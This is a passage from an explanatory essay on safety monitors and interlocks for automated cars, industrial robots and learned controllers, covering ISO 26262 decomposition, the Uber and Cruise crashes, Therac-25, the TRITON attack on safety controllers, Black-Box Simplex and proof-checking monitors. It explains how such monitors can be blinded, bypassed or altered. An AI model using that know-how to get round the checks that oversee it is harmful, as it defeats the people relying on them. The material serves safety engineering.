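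Barr's evidence about the monitor is much stronger than his evidence about the crash. The tests show that several layers of protection could miss the death of a single task, but not that a task died in Bookout's car. Restarting the engine erased any trace of such a failure. Barr said he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, but the jury only had to decide what was more likely than not.

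It's also hard to estimate how often such a failure would occur. Koopman calculates that the roughly 430,000 Camrys built in a year would together have about 31 dangerous hardware faults per chip per year, assuming one fault per 100,000 hours and that 2% of faults are dangerous. Only some of those faults would stop Task X, and even fewer would stop it while the throttle was wide open. Toyota's 35 million miles of testing could easily have missed a failure that rare.

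An E-Gas monitor would have been more likely to detect this failure. Its Level 2 calculates a torque limit from the pedal position and compares the engine's torque with it, so a throttle stuck open after the driver releases the pedal would push the torque over the limit. Toyota's monitor mostly checked whether the throttle followed the main processor's commands, and the main processor was the component that had failed.

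### Splitting a safety requirement

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, first appeared in 2011. It rates each hazard by how badly it could injure people (S, from 1 to 3), how often the situation arises (E, from 1 to 4) and how hard it is for people to avoid harm (C, from 1 to 3). The standard gives the result in a table, which a simple sum reproduces:

| S + E + C | Rating |
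|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM |

A common, potentially fatal hazard that nearly every driver can control scores 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, or ASIL B. If the car has no driver, the same hazard can score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or ASIL D. Removing the driver makes the requirements much stricter, even if the engine and its software stay the same.

Developing a large program to ASIL D is extremely expensive, and nobody knows how to develop a neural network to that level in the usual way. The standard therefore allows *decomposition*, in which two independent parts share a requirement. An ASIL D requirement can be split into B and B, C and A, or D and QM. In the last case, engineers develop a simple monitor to D, the strictest level, and the complicated function needs only ordinary quality management (QM) for that requirement.

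When parts share a requirement, each must be able to meet it by itself. A monitor can share the requirement "never accelerate without a command" because it can cut the power, but it can share "keep steering" only if it can steer.

The two parts also have to be independent. Suppose a learned driving program makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, and its monitor misses one such mistake in 100,000. If the two failures are unrelated, a dangerous mistake gets through at a rate of

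$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-8} \text{ per hour}$$

Now suppose that 1% of the program's mistakes have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as glare on a camera they share. Those mistakes alone get through at a rate of

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-5} \text{ per hour}$$

That is a thousand times worse, and improving the monitor's logic would hardly help. These numbers are invented, and ISO 26262 does not justify decomposition by multiplying probabilities this way. It requires engineers to look for causes that could make both parts fail, such as a shared power supply, sensor or design error. Toyota's single input block is an example.

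*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) applies this approach to automated driving. Running the main and safety programs on the same computer defeats the purpose of having both. In one of the paper's designs, the main program has its own computer and the safety program runs on two lockstep cores, which allows the safety program to reach ASIL D.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

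ISO 26262 deals with faults, meaning parts that do not work as designed. A neural network can miss a pedestrian in unusual clothing even if its code is correct and the chip works. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards like this, where the system works as designed but the design is not good enough.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. Developers must turn the car's safety requirements into requirements for the learned component, and show that their training and test data cover the situations in which the car will drive. They must also collect evidence for a safety argument and keep watching for problems after the car is on the road. The document treats monitors and redundant components as ways to reduce the risk from a model's mistakes.

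This work supports decomposition but does not replace it. For example, test data can show that a network often fails in low sun. Engineers then know that a monitor using the same type of camera would probably fail at the same time, so they should use radar for the monitor instead.

### Two accidents with automated cars

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. It recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid braking for false alarms. The safety driver had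 been looking at her phone.

At about 43 mph (19 m/s), the car covers 23 metres in 1.2 seconds, but it needs 26 metres to stop when braking hard at 7 m/s². Braking at once might therefore not have prevented the impact, but it would have greatly reduced its speed.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber disabled it whenever the computer was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for which command took priority if both systems sent one. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

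The Volvo system was a separately developed check with its own sensors, as decomposition requires. But it didn't meet Anderson's requirement that a check must always be invoked, because Uber had switched it off when nobody had worked out how to connect it to the new controller. After the crash, Uber changed its design so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

A different problem caused the injuries in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. An engineering analysis commissioned for Cruise found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software was programmed to move the car out of traffic after such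 a collision.

Pulling over was the fallback manoeuvre, meant to make the car safe. It is a sensible response to a broken sensor on a busy road, but dangerous if someone is under the car. The car was outside the safe set for this fallback, and its software did not detect this.

A simple rule could have prevented the dragging: after any collision, the car must not move until a person confirms that the area around it is clear. Like the rule for the radiation beam, it needs one bit of memory, which a crash sensor sets and a remote operator clears. But the rule would also keep a car on a railway crossing if it stopped there after a minor bump. Cruise changed its software to keep its cars stationary after certain collisions.

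### How current automated cars arrange the check

An engine monitor can cut the power and leave the rest to the driver, but a driverless car's backup must be able to drive, because a car on a motorway has to keep steering and braking until it reaches a safe place. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) proposes a separate supervisor that can take over from the main system and perform a safety manoeuvre. It describes such monitors as a variant of Simplex.

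Manufacturers have begun to build large versions of this design. In January 2026, NVIDIA described a system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in which an end-to-end neural network does most of the driving while a conventional program runs in parallel. An evaluator checks whether the network's plan is safe enough. If it isn't, the car follows the conventional program. A human driver must still supervise. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, wrote in December 2025 that a separate onboard layer checks the routes its learned driving model generates.

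Mobileye has published a design with three parts. A primary system proposes a path, a guardian judges whether it is safe, and the car switches to a fallback system's path if the guardian rejects it. The car gets a safe path as long as any two of the three parts work correctly:

| Faulty part | What happens |
|---|---|
| Primary system | the guardian rejects its path, and the car follows the fallback |
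| Guardian | the car may follow either path, and both are safe |
| Fallback | the guardian accepts the primary system's path |

If each part fails independently with probability $p$ in a given situation, the chance that at least two fail is about $3p^2$. If $p$ is one in 10,000, that chance is about three in 100 million. As with any decomposition, the real figure can be much higher if the parts share a cause of failure.

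None of these checks would fit on the small chips that monitor engines. To judge whether a path is safe, the guardian has to find the other cars and pedestrians, which takes cameras or other sensors and a lot of computing. The RSS rule takes only a few calculations once the guardian has the distance and speed of the car ahead, but measuring them accurately is harder.

A small device can still check whether the large computers are working. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) describes several layers of monitoring. One safety controller sends test questions to the other main computers, much like Level 3 of E-Gas. This reveals memory and processor faults that a simple regular signal would miss. The layer that manages the others also checks the actuators, the power supply and the data network. This layer needs only modest computing power but must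 be highly reliable.

Such a device would detect a crashed computer or a failed brake circuit within a fraction of a second. It would not have helped in Tempe, where the computers were running normally and had misjudged a person crossing the road.

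## When is a physical interlock better than a program?

Most checks in aircraft and cars are programs. Many factory machines also have an *interlock*, a device that physically prevents a dangerous action unless a condition is met. For example, a switch on a machine's door can cut the motor's power whenever the door is open. An interlock is better than a program if a simple switch can detect the danger, cutting the power removes the danger, and the rule is unlikely to change.

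### One circuit, step by step

Suppose a robot arm works behind a fence with one door. The door switch has two separate contacts, and each feeds one *relay*, a switch that an electromagnet holds closed. When current stops flowing through the electromagnet, a spring opens the relay. The motor's power runs through both relays in series, so either one can stop the motor.

Each relay also has a small monitoring contact that is closed only while the relay is off. A rigid link joins this contact to the relay's power contact, so the two can never be closed at the same time. The start button's current has to pass through both monitoring contacts.

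1. The operator closes the door, which closes both door contacts. The motor stays off.
2. The operator presses the start button. Current reaches both coils, and the relays connect the motor. A capacitor or a third relay keeps the current flowing until both have closed. Each relay then feeds its own coil through a holding contact, so the operator can release the button.
3. Somebody opens the door, which forces both door contacts apart. The coils lose their current, and the springs disconnect the motor.
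4. Somebody closes the door. The motor stays off because the holding contacts are now open.

The holding contacts store one bit, much like the automaton for the radiation beam and its shield. The circuit also responds safely to single faults:

| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| A wire to a coil breaks | That relay opens and the motor stops. |
| The power contact of relay 1 welds shut | Relay 2 still stops the motor when the door opens. The link holds relay 1's monitoring contact open, so the motor can't start again until somebody replaces the relay. |
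| A crushed cable bypasses one door contact | Opening the door releases only the other relay, which stops the motor. The next start fails. |

The circuit fails if both power contacts weld before anyone opens the door. Suppose each relay fails this way at a rate $\lambda$ of once in 10 million hours, and somebody opens the door every $T$ hours. If the failures are independent, both relays fail between two openings at a rate of about

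$$\lambda^2 T$$

With $T$ = 8 hours, that is 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per hour. If the door opens only once a year, the rate is about a thousand times higher. A single cause, such as a short circuit in the motor, could also weld both contacts at once. If 1% of the failures have such a cause, they add 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is more than either rate above, so the circuit also needs a fuse.

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation (Council of the EU, 2023) requires a machine to stop, or be unable to start, if part of an interlocked guard is missing or fails. The guard door also needs a lock if a person could reach the danger before it has passed. For example, a saw that takes eight seconds to stop needs a lock because a person could open the door and reach the blade in less time.

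### Safety controllers

A production line with 30 doors and several robots would need a cabinet full of relays, and every change would mean new wiring. Manufacturers therefore often use a *safety controller*, an industrial computer that reads the switches and runs the rules as a program. The safety PLC in Agility's Digit is one example.

A safety controller typically has two or more processors that compare their results. It also tests its outputs by switching them off for a fraction of a millisecond, too briefly for the motor's relay to open, and checking that the voltage drops. If the voltage doesn't drop, the controller cuts the power through a second output. Unlike a simple relay circuit, a safety controller can use speed and distance to calculate whether a machine can still stop in time.

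The international standard IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions. It treats functions needed at most once a year separately from those needed more often or all the time.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or constant use | Average probability of failure when needed, for rare use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
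| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

At the highest failure rate SIL 3 allows, one machine has a dangerous failure about once in 1,100 years of continuous operation. Ten thousand machines would together have one about every six weeks. But a failure hurts someone only if the danger arises before anyone repairs the fault.

These bands apply to random hardware failures. A programming error has no comparable rate, because it causes a failure whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. For software, IEC 61508 instead prescribes development and testing methods that get stricter with each level.

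### The Therac-25 accidents

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited made the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

The machine had two treatment modes. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a target, and a filter evened out and greatly weakened the resulting X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on without the filter, the patient received an enormous dose.

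The older Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. One programmer had written that software over several years, partly by reusing routines from earlier machines. It ran on a computer with only 32K of memory, but even a small program must be analysed to be safe, and AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. The analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying the number.

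In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then quickly corrected it. The software handled the correction badly:

1. After the first entry, it began setting the machine's bending magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
2. During this time, it was supposed to watch for changes. But a routine cleared the flag for this check after the first magnet, so the software missed later corrections.
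3. Another part of the software read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. The screen reported that the beam was ready, although the beam settings were still those for X-rays.

The patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations suggested the dose was 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second. The machine shut down with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose that was too low, so the operator pressed a key to continue. The patient died five months later. In April, another patient in Tyler received an overdose in the same way and died within three weeks.

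The Therac-20 had the same software error. At the University of Chicago, physicist Frank Borger noticed that its fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever new students used it. He traced this to the way they edited their entries. The protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance. Such direct comparisons are rare in accident records, and this one strongly supports keeping the interlock.

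An interlock can also hide a fault. The Therac-20's circuits kept it safe, so its record was poor evidence that the software it shared with the Therac-25 was safe without them. Similarly, if a robot with a learned controller has never hurt anyone while an interlock was in place, engineers should check how often the interlock stopped it before they consider removing the interlock.

Fixing individual errors wasn't enough. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable. It changed the switch system and claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. Patients in Tyler and Yakima, Washington, later received overdoses. An outside consultant had recommended an independent sensor for the turntable's position after the Hamilton accident, but AECL did not install one at the time.

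According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a later inspection found no improper paths through two critical software functions, but the code was too complex for the inspectors to be confident in it. AECL therefore added interlocks that did not depend on the computer. Leveson and Turner describe a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse. In the accidents, the shutdown had taken about 0.3 seconds, long enough for many pulses.

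### An attack on safety controllers

In 2017, attackers targeted the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant, located in Saudi Arabia according to Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that a Russian government employee and others installed malware, now known as TRITON, on the controllers so they could disable the plant's protection while everything appeared normal. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down twice.

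Disabling a safety controller does not by itself cause an accident, because other equipment runs the plant. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) warned that the malware could be very damaging if attackers combined it with another attack on that equipment.

The controllers had a key switch on the front, and engineers could reprogram them when it was set to "program". Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that at the time of the attack, the key was in that position and the safety system was connected to the plant's operating network. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, advises customers to avoid both, and to remove the key and lock it away.

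The controller's extra processors, like lockstep cores, don't help if they all run the same altered program. A correctness proof doesn't help either, because it covers only the original program, which the attacker has replaced.

Nobody can turn a key or move a wire over a network. An attacker could bypass the door circuit only by entering the factory or persuading somebody inside to help. The key protects the program only if it physically disconnects whatever is needed to change the program. If software merely reads the key's position, altered software can ignore it.

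A wired interlock can also lose this advantage if a computer controls when it applies. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### What fixed wiring costs

A door switch can detect that the door is open, but not whether the arm is moving or how far away a person is, so the circuit has to stop the arm every time the door opens. If workers open the door 20 times in an eight-hour shift and each stop lasts two minutes, the robot loses 40 minutes, or 8% of the shift. A safety controller with a distance sensor could slow the arm instead of stopping it while the person is far away.

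People also get used to frequent stops. The Therac-25's software often paused treatment, and one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Operators could resume treatment with a single keypress, up to five times in a row. One operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to the malfunction messages. Workers have a similar reason to tape down a door switch that slows their work.

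The Machinery Regulation requires guards that are hard to bypass but let people do essential work, if possible without removing the guard or disabling the protection. If the machine has to run with a guard open, the operator selects a special mode in which dangerous functions work only under reduced risk and while someone keeps operating a control. All other operating modes are off, and nobody can trigger a dangerous movement by touching a sensor.

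Fixed wiring is also hard to correct. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as an overlooked situation, rather than from coding errors. Engineers can make the same mistakes when they design a circuit. If they put the door switch on the wrong side of a dangerous area, an electrician has to visit every machine to move it, whereas a safety controller may need only a new program.

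A machine can use both a program and a physical interlock. The safety controller slows the arm when someone approaches, and the door circuit cuts the power if someone enters. The door circuit then acts less often, and it still works if somebody alters the controller's program, as long as the circuit's wiring does not pass through the controller.

### Machines that fall when the power is cut

A door circuit works for the arm because the arm is safe once it has stopped and its brakes hold it in place. A walking robot, however, needs power to balance. Brakes that lock its joints don't solve this, because a robot locked mid-step can topple.

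For a rough estimate of the danger, treat the robot as a uniform pole of height $L$ that falls over from upright. Its top hits the floor at a speed of

$$v = \sqrt{3gL}$$

For a robot 1.75 metres tall, that is about 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

The robot therefore has to crouch or sit down before it loses power, as Digit does in its Category 1 stop. Suppose this takes two seconds and a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. The person covers 3.2 metres in that time and should still be at least 1.75 metres away at the end, in case the robot falls. A robot standing still has to begin crouching when the person is about 5 metres away, and one walking towards the person has to begin earlier.

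A timer relay could cut the power after two seconds, whatever the controller does. But the balancing software has to work until then, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base. If that software is a learned model, the small check can no longer guarantee a safe stop by itself. It can only trigger the stop early enough that the machine would not hit anyone if it fell.

The Machinery Regulation normally requires a machine's actuators to lose power once it has stopped, but a machine that needs to keep its power can have an *operational stop*, in which the stopped condition is monitored and maintained. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and it may trigger protective movements. The Regulation also requires that a power failure not lead to a hazardous situation. This is difficult for a robot that needs power to stand, so it may need a reserve battery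 and enough distance from people.

Existing standards fit these robots badly. According to a proposal for a new standard, published by the British trade association MTA, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots. The main standard for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026, ISO had started consultation on a committee draft, which still needs further votes before publication. The German standards body DIN began a project in March 2026 to adopt the standard. The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home. A second part will cover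 installing such robots for particular jobs.

### Safety layers in AI-controlled robots

Makers of AI-controlled robots now rely heavily on programmable checks, such as Digit's safety PLC and the state machine in NVIDIA's forklift example. Neither lets the large model make the final decision to stop.

The forklift's state machine can turn off the onboard protection inside a trailer, so an attacker who altered its program could leave the protection off everywhere. A wired limit, such as a switch that detects the trailer, could reduce this risk by preventing the program from turning off the protection anywhere else.

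The barriers around Agility's deployed robots protect people even if the robot's model and its PLC both fail. Agility plans to replace the barriers with AI that detects people, which would remove this last protection.

In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered cybersecurity or standards. TRITON suggests this is a serious gap for robots whose last check is a program.

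### What the EU requires of safety functions that learn

The Machinery Regulation, which will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to set the limits of a machine's safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a danger, even while the machine is learning. A robot may therefore learn a faster way to pick up a parcel, as long as it doesn't raise its own speed limit near people.

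There are further requirements for control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour that work with varying levels of autonomy:

- They must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. A fence or limit switch can enforce the space, but usually not the task.
- If software performs the safety function, the system must be able to record data about its safety decisions and keep them for a year.
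- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

The Regulation also addresses the kind of weakness that TRITON exploited. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software against accidental and deliberate corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of changes to its software. Records of uploaded safety software must remain available for five years.

According to the European Parliament, a safety component that uses machine learning and has self-evolving behaviour needs an assessment by an outside body. The same applies to machinery with such a system built in, if the system performs a safety function and has not been sold separately. A robot with a learned controller and a fixed monitor therefore seems to avoid this requirement, as long as the learned part has no safety function. This gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep the controller and the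 monitor separate.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear because, as the certification company Intertek (2025) points out, the Regulation does not define the term. It could cover only systems that keep learning after deployment, or also the far more common systems that finish learning beforehand. Under the narrower reading, a network that detects people and no longer changes after training might not need an outside assessment, even though missing a person would be just as dangerous.

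According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an EU law called the Digital Omnibus on AI moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission still has to write those requirements.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force. |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply. |
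| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the new requirements for high-risk AI in machinery to apply. |

Manufacturers may use standards adopted under the AI Act to show that their AI complies until specific standards exist under the Machinery Regulation. The general requirements for stopping, interlocks and fixed safety limits will apply from January 2027, up to 18 months before the detailed rules for high-risk AI.

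## Can a powerful model supply a proof that a weak device only has to check?

A door switch or a fixed speed limit stops many harmless movements because a small device cannot work out which movements are dangerous. The main computer often can, but nobody can trust its answer. One solution is for the main computer to send evidence with its answer that the small device can check by itself.

Checking an answer often takes far less computation than finding it. A program can factor 10,403 by trying the prime numbers in turn, and it succeeds at the 26th, which is 101. Checking that 101 × 103 = 10,403 takes one multiplication. For the product of two ten-digit primes, the same search takes at least 50 million divisions, but the check is still one multiplication. A microcontroller can do that in a few instructions, and the check is valid no matter who found the factors or how.

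### Proof-carrying code

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applies this idea to programs from an untrusted source. The computer that will run the program publishes a safety rule. The producer writes the program, proves that it obeys the rule, and sends both. A small checker works out from the program the conditions it must meet to obey the rule. It then checks that each step of the proof is valid and that the proof establishes exactly those conditions. If either check fails, it rejects the program.

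Suppose the rule is that a program may write only to memory cells 0 to 9. The program receives a number $i$, stops unless $i$ is between 0 and 7, and otherwise writes to cell $i+1$. From this the checker derives the condition

$$0 \le i \le 7 \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le i+1 \le 9$$

The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic. If an attacker later changes the 7 in the program to 12, the checker derives a different condition, which is false and so has no valid proof. Loops are harder because the producer has to find a statement that stays true on every pass, though the checker only has to confirm it.

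Unlike a digital signature on an update, which shows who approved a program, a proof shows what the program can do, so its producer can be a language model that often makes mistakes. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again.

### Checking a plan before each movement

A proof about a program covers every possible run. A monitor that only has to decide on the next command can ask for much less. In the Black-Box Simplex architecture, which Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, describe, every proposed command comes with a plan for reaching safety afterwards. In ordinary Simplex, engineers have to prove beforehand that the backup works. Here the backup can be as untrustworthy as the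 main controller, because the monitor checks each plan. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The controller chooses its next command.
2. The backup adds a sequence of commands that should bring the machine to safety after that.
3. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. It accepts the sequence only if the machine stays within its limits throughout and would remain safe if it repeated the last command forever.
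4. If the monitor accepts the sequence, it stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise, it keeps the old one.
5. The monitor sends the first command of the stored sequence to the actuators and removes it from the list, unless it is the only one left.

An example is a cart that gets one command per second and can speed up or brake at 2 m/s². It starts 10 metres from a wall, moving at 2 m/s.

| Cycle | Distance and speed | Proposed sequence (m/s²) | Distance needed | Result | Command carried out |
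|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m, 2 m/s | +2, −2, −2, 0 | 7 m | accepted | +2 |
| 2 | 7 m, 4 m/s | +2, −2, −2, −2, 0 | 14 m | rejected | −2, from the stored sequence |
| 3 | 4 m, 2 m/s | 0, −2, 0 | 3 m | accepted | 0 |

In the second cycle, the cart brakes by following the sequence still in memory from the first cycle, with its first command removed. In the third, the controller makes a reasonable proposal and regains control. The cart also follows the stored sequence if a proposal arrives late or not at all, or if the monitor runs out of time to check it.

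The machine always has a safe sequence to follow, whatever the two controllers do, and the proof is short. The machine starts with a safe sequence, such as standing still. After it carries out the first command, the rest of the sequence is still safe, and the monitor replaces a safe sequence only with another safe one. How much work the machine gets done still depends on how good the controllers' proposals are.

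Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two simulations. In one, robots standing in a circle all had to cross to the opposite side. The researchers weakened both controllers by cutting their calculations short. With seven robots, the backup controller once proposed paths that crossed, so the monitor used the stored sequence instead. With twelve robots, the monitor rejected ten proposals. All twelve still arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7.

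The other simulation sent groups of F-16s towards each other across a circle. The backup used the compressed ACAS Xu networks, which engineers had designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, with the monitor's 1,500-foot limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

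With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but made the aircraft turn much further off course than necessary. The monitor intervened only as much as the limit required. With fifteen aircraft, they flew in a pattern similar to a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

These results are impressive for two unreliable controllers, but the check took a lot of computing. The simulation ran on a laptop at about 55 times real time for one aircraft. With all fifteen aircraft, the same laptop could simulate only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, far less than the minute an aircraft needs to turn round at 3 degrees per second. The researchers used Python, so faster code would help, and a car or a cart is much easier to simulate.

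The stored sequence is also a fixed list of commands, so it cannot react to disturbances such as a gust of wind. The monitor can allow for them by simulating a set of possible states, which took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots, but the set grows with every step. A fixed list would be a poor backup for a walking robot, which has to keep correcting its balance.

### Checking a learned certificate near the current state

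A proposal can also take the form of a *certificate*, a function $B$ that gives each state of the machine a number. The certificate proves that the machine is safe if three conditions hold:

- $B(x) \ge 0$ in every state where the machine may start.
- $B(x) < 0$ in every unsafe state.
- Wherever $B(x) = 0$, the machine's motion does not make $B$ fall.

A machine that starts with $B$ at zero or above can then never reach an unsafe state. For a vehicle approaching a wall at speed $v$ and distance $d$, the function $d - v^2/(2b)$ is such a certificate under full braking. For more complicated machines, engineers can train a neural network to act as $B$, but someone then has to check that the network meets the conditions. As with stored tables, each added variable multiplies the number of states to check, although the machine will pass through very few of them.

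*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) therefore checks the certificate during operation, and only near the current state. At each step, the monitor calculates every state that the machine could reach within a set time, given the known limits on its commands. If none of them is unsafe, the machine carries on. Otherwise, the monitor searches for the nearby boundary where $B$ is zero. The network's units either pass their input through or output zero, so the network divides the states into regions, and $B$ is linear within each one. The monitor checks the regions that the boundary crosses one by one, moving from each to its neighbours, and triggers a fail-safe if any region breaks the conditions.

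The test used a simulated satellite that had to approach another satellite while staying inside a safe corridor. The table compares a full check done beforehand with the monitor's alarms in 323 runs.

| Network (layers × units per layer) | Full check beforehand | Alarms when looking 4 seconds ahead | Alarms when looking 20 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | proved valid in 50 seconds | 0 | 0 |
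| 4 × 8 | proved valid in 253 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 8 × 16 | unfinished after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 × 16 | found invalid in 6 seconds | 5 | 181 |

The monitor needed less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, and the satellite received a new command every 100 milliseconds. The method is most useful for a network like the 8 × 16 one, where the full check produced no result. That network's roughly 2,000 parameters take up about 8 KB, so a small chip could easily store them.

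An alarm means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could go, not that the satellite is about to leave the corridor. With the longer horizon, the 8 × 16 network would have triggered the fail-safe in about half the runs. Engineers can't simply choose the shorter horizon, because the horizon has to be long enough for the fail-safe to work. The 16-millisecond figure is an average, but the guarantee requires every check to finish on time. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks can require more computation near the edge of the certified region, where a late answer would do the most harm.

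### Proofs about the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues want to extend this approach from single machines to powerful AI systems. They argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence and propose using three components instead: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic.

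Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a related proposal in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) for *provably compliant hardware*, meaning devices that provably meet their own specifications. Such a device would permit an action only after checking a proof that the action follows its rules. AI would do the harder job of finding the proofs, and people would have to trust only the checkers and the rules.

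The main objection is that even a correct proof can't guarantee safety if its model of the world is wrong. Suppose a forklift takes three seconds to stop, and its model assumes that people walk at no more than 1.6 m/s. The proof requires it to leave 4.8 metres for a person's movement. Somebody who runs at 3 m/s covers 9 metres in that time, so the forklift can hit them even though the proof has no errors. A supporter of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* could reply that the model should be cautious and assume running, but then the forklift would stop far more often.

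Perception adds to the difficulty. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, sensor noise, hidden objects and unfamiliar conditions make the model of the surroundings uncertain, and better perception alone cannot remove that uncertainty.

Models of much simpler things contain mistakes too. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) found an error in the official mathematical model of RISC-V processors, even though people design these processors to follow written rules.

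The objection matters more for some safety claims than for others. Engineers need a few measurable numbers to prove that an arm behind a fence stops within half a metre, but they would need a model of everything a child might do to prove that a household robot never injures anyone. Guaranteed Safe AI is convincing for the arm, but nobody has shown how to build the model that the household robot would need.

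### Has AI made proofs cheap?

In mathematics, powerful models have supplied proofs that a computer only has to check. In September 2026, dozens of Claude agents and one researcher at Anthropic completed a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents then proved it again in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. They had a head start that included 47 results from the earlier proof. The new proof was almost two million lines long, one-seventh the length of the first.

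Operating systems also take much less work to verify than they used to. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code. This took 102 days, including building their verification framework, compared with 11 person-years for the first seL4 proof. The xv6 proof covers the machine code, the startup code, several processor cores and devices that write directly to memory, much of which the seL4 proofs leave out. The work also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

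The proof has about 240 lines for every line of xv6, ten times the ratio in the first seL4 proof, but nobody has to read them. The two researchers still had to plan the proof and help design its intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were three times as long as their paper. Their theorem also does not show that every program keeps making progress. A safety monitor needs that guarantee, because one running on xv6 could in principle wait forever for its turn.

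Other projects have had similar success:

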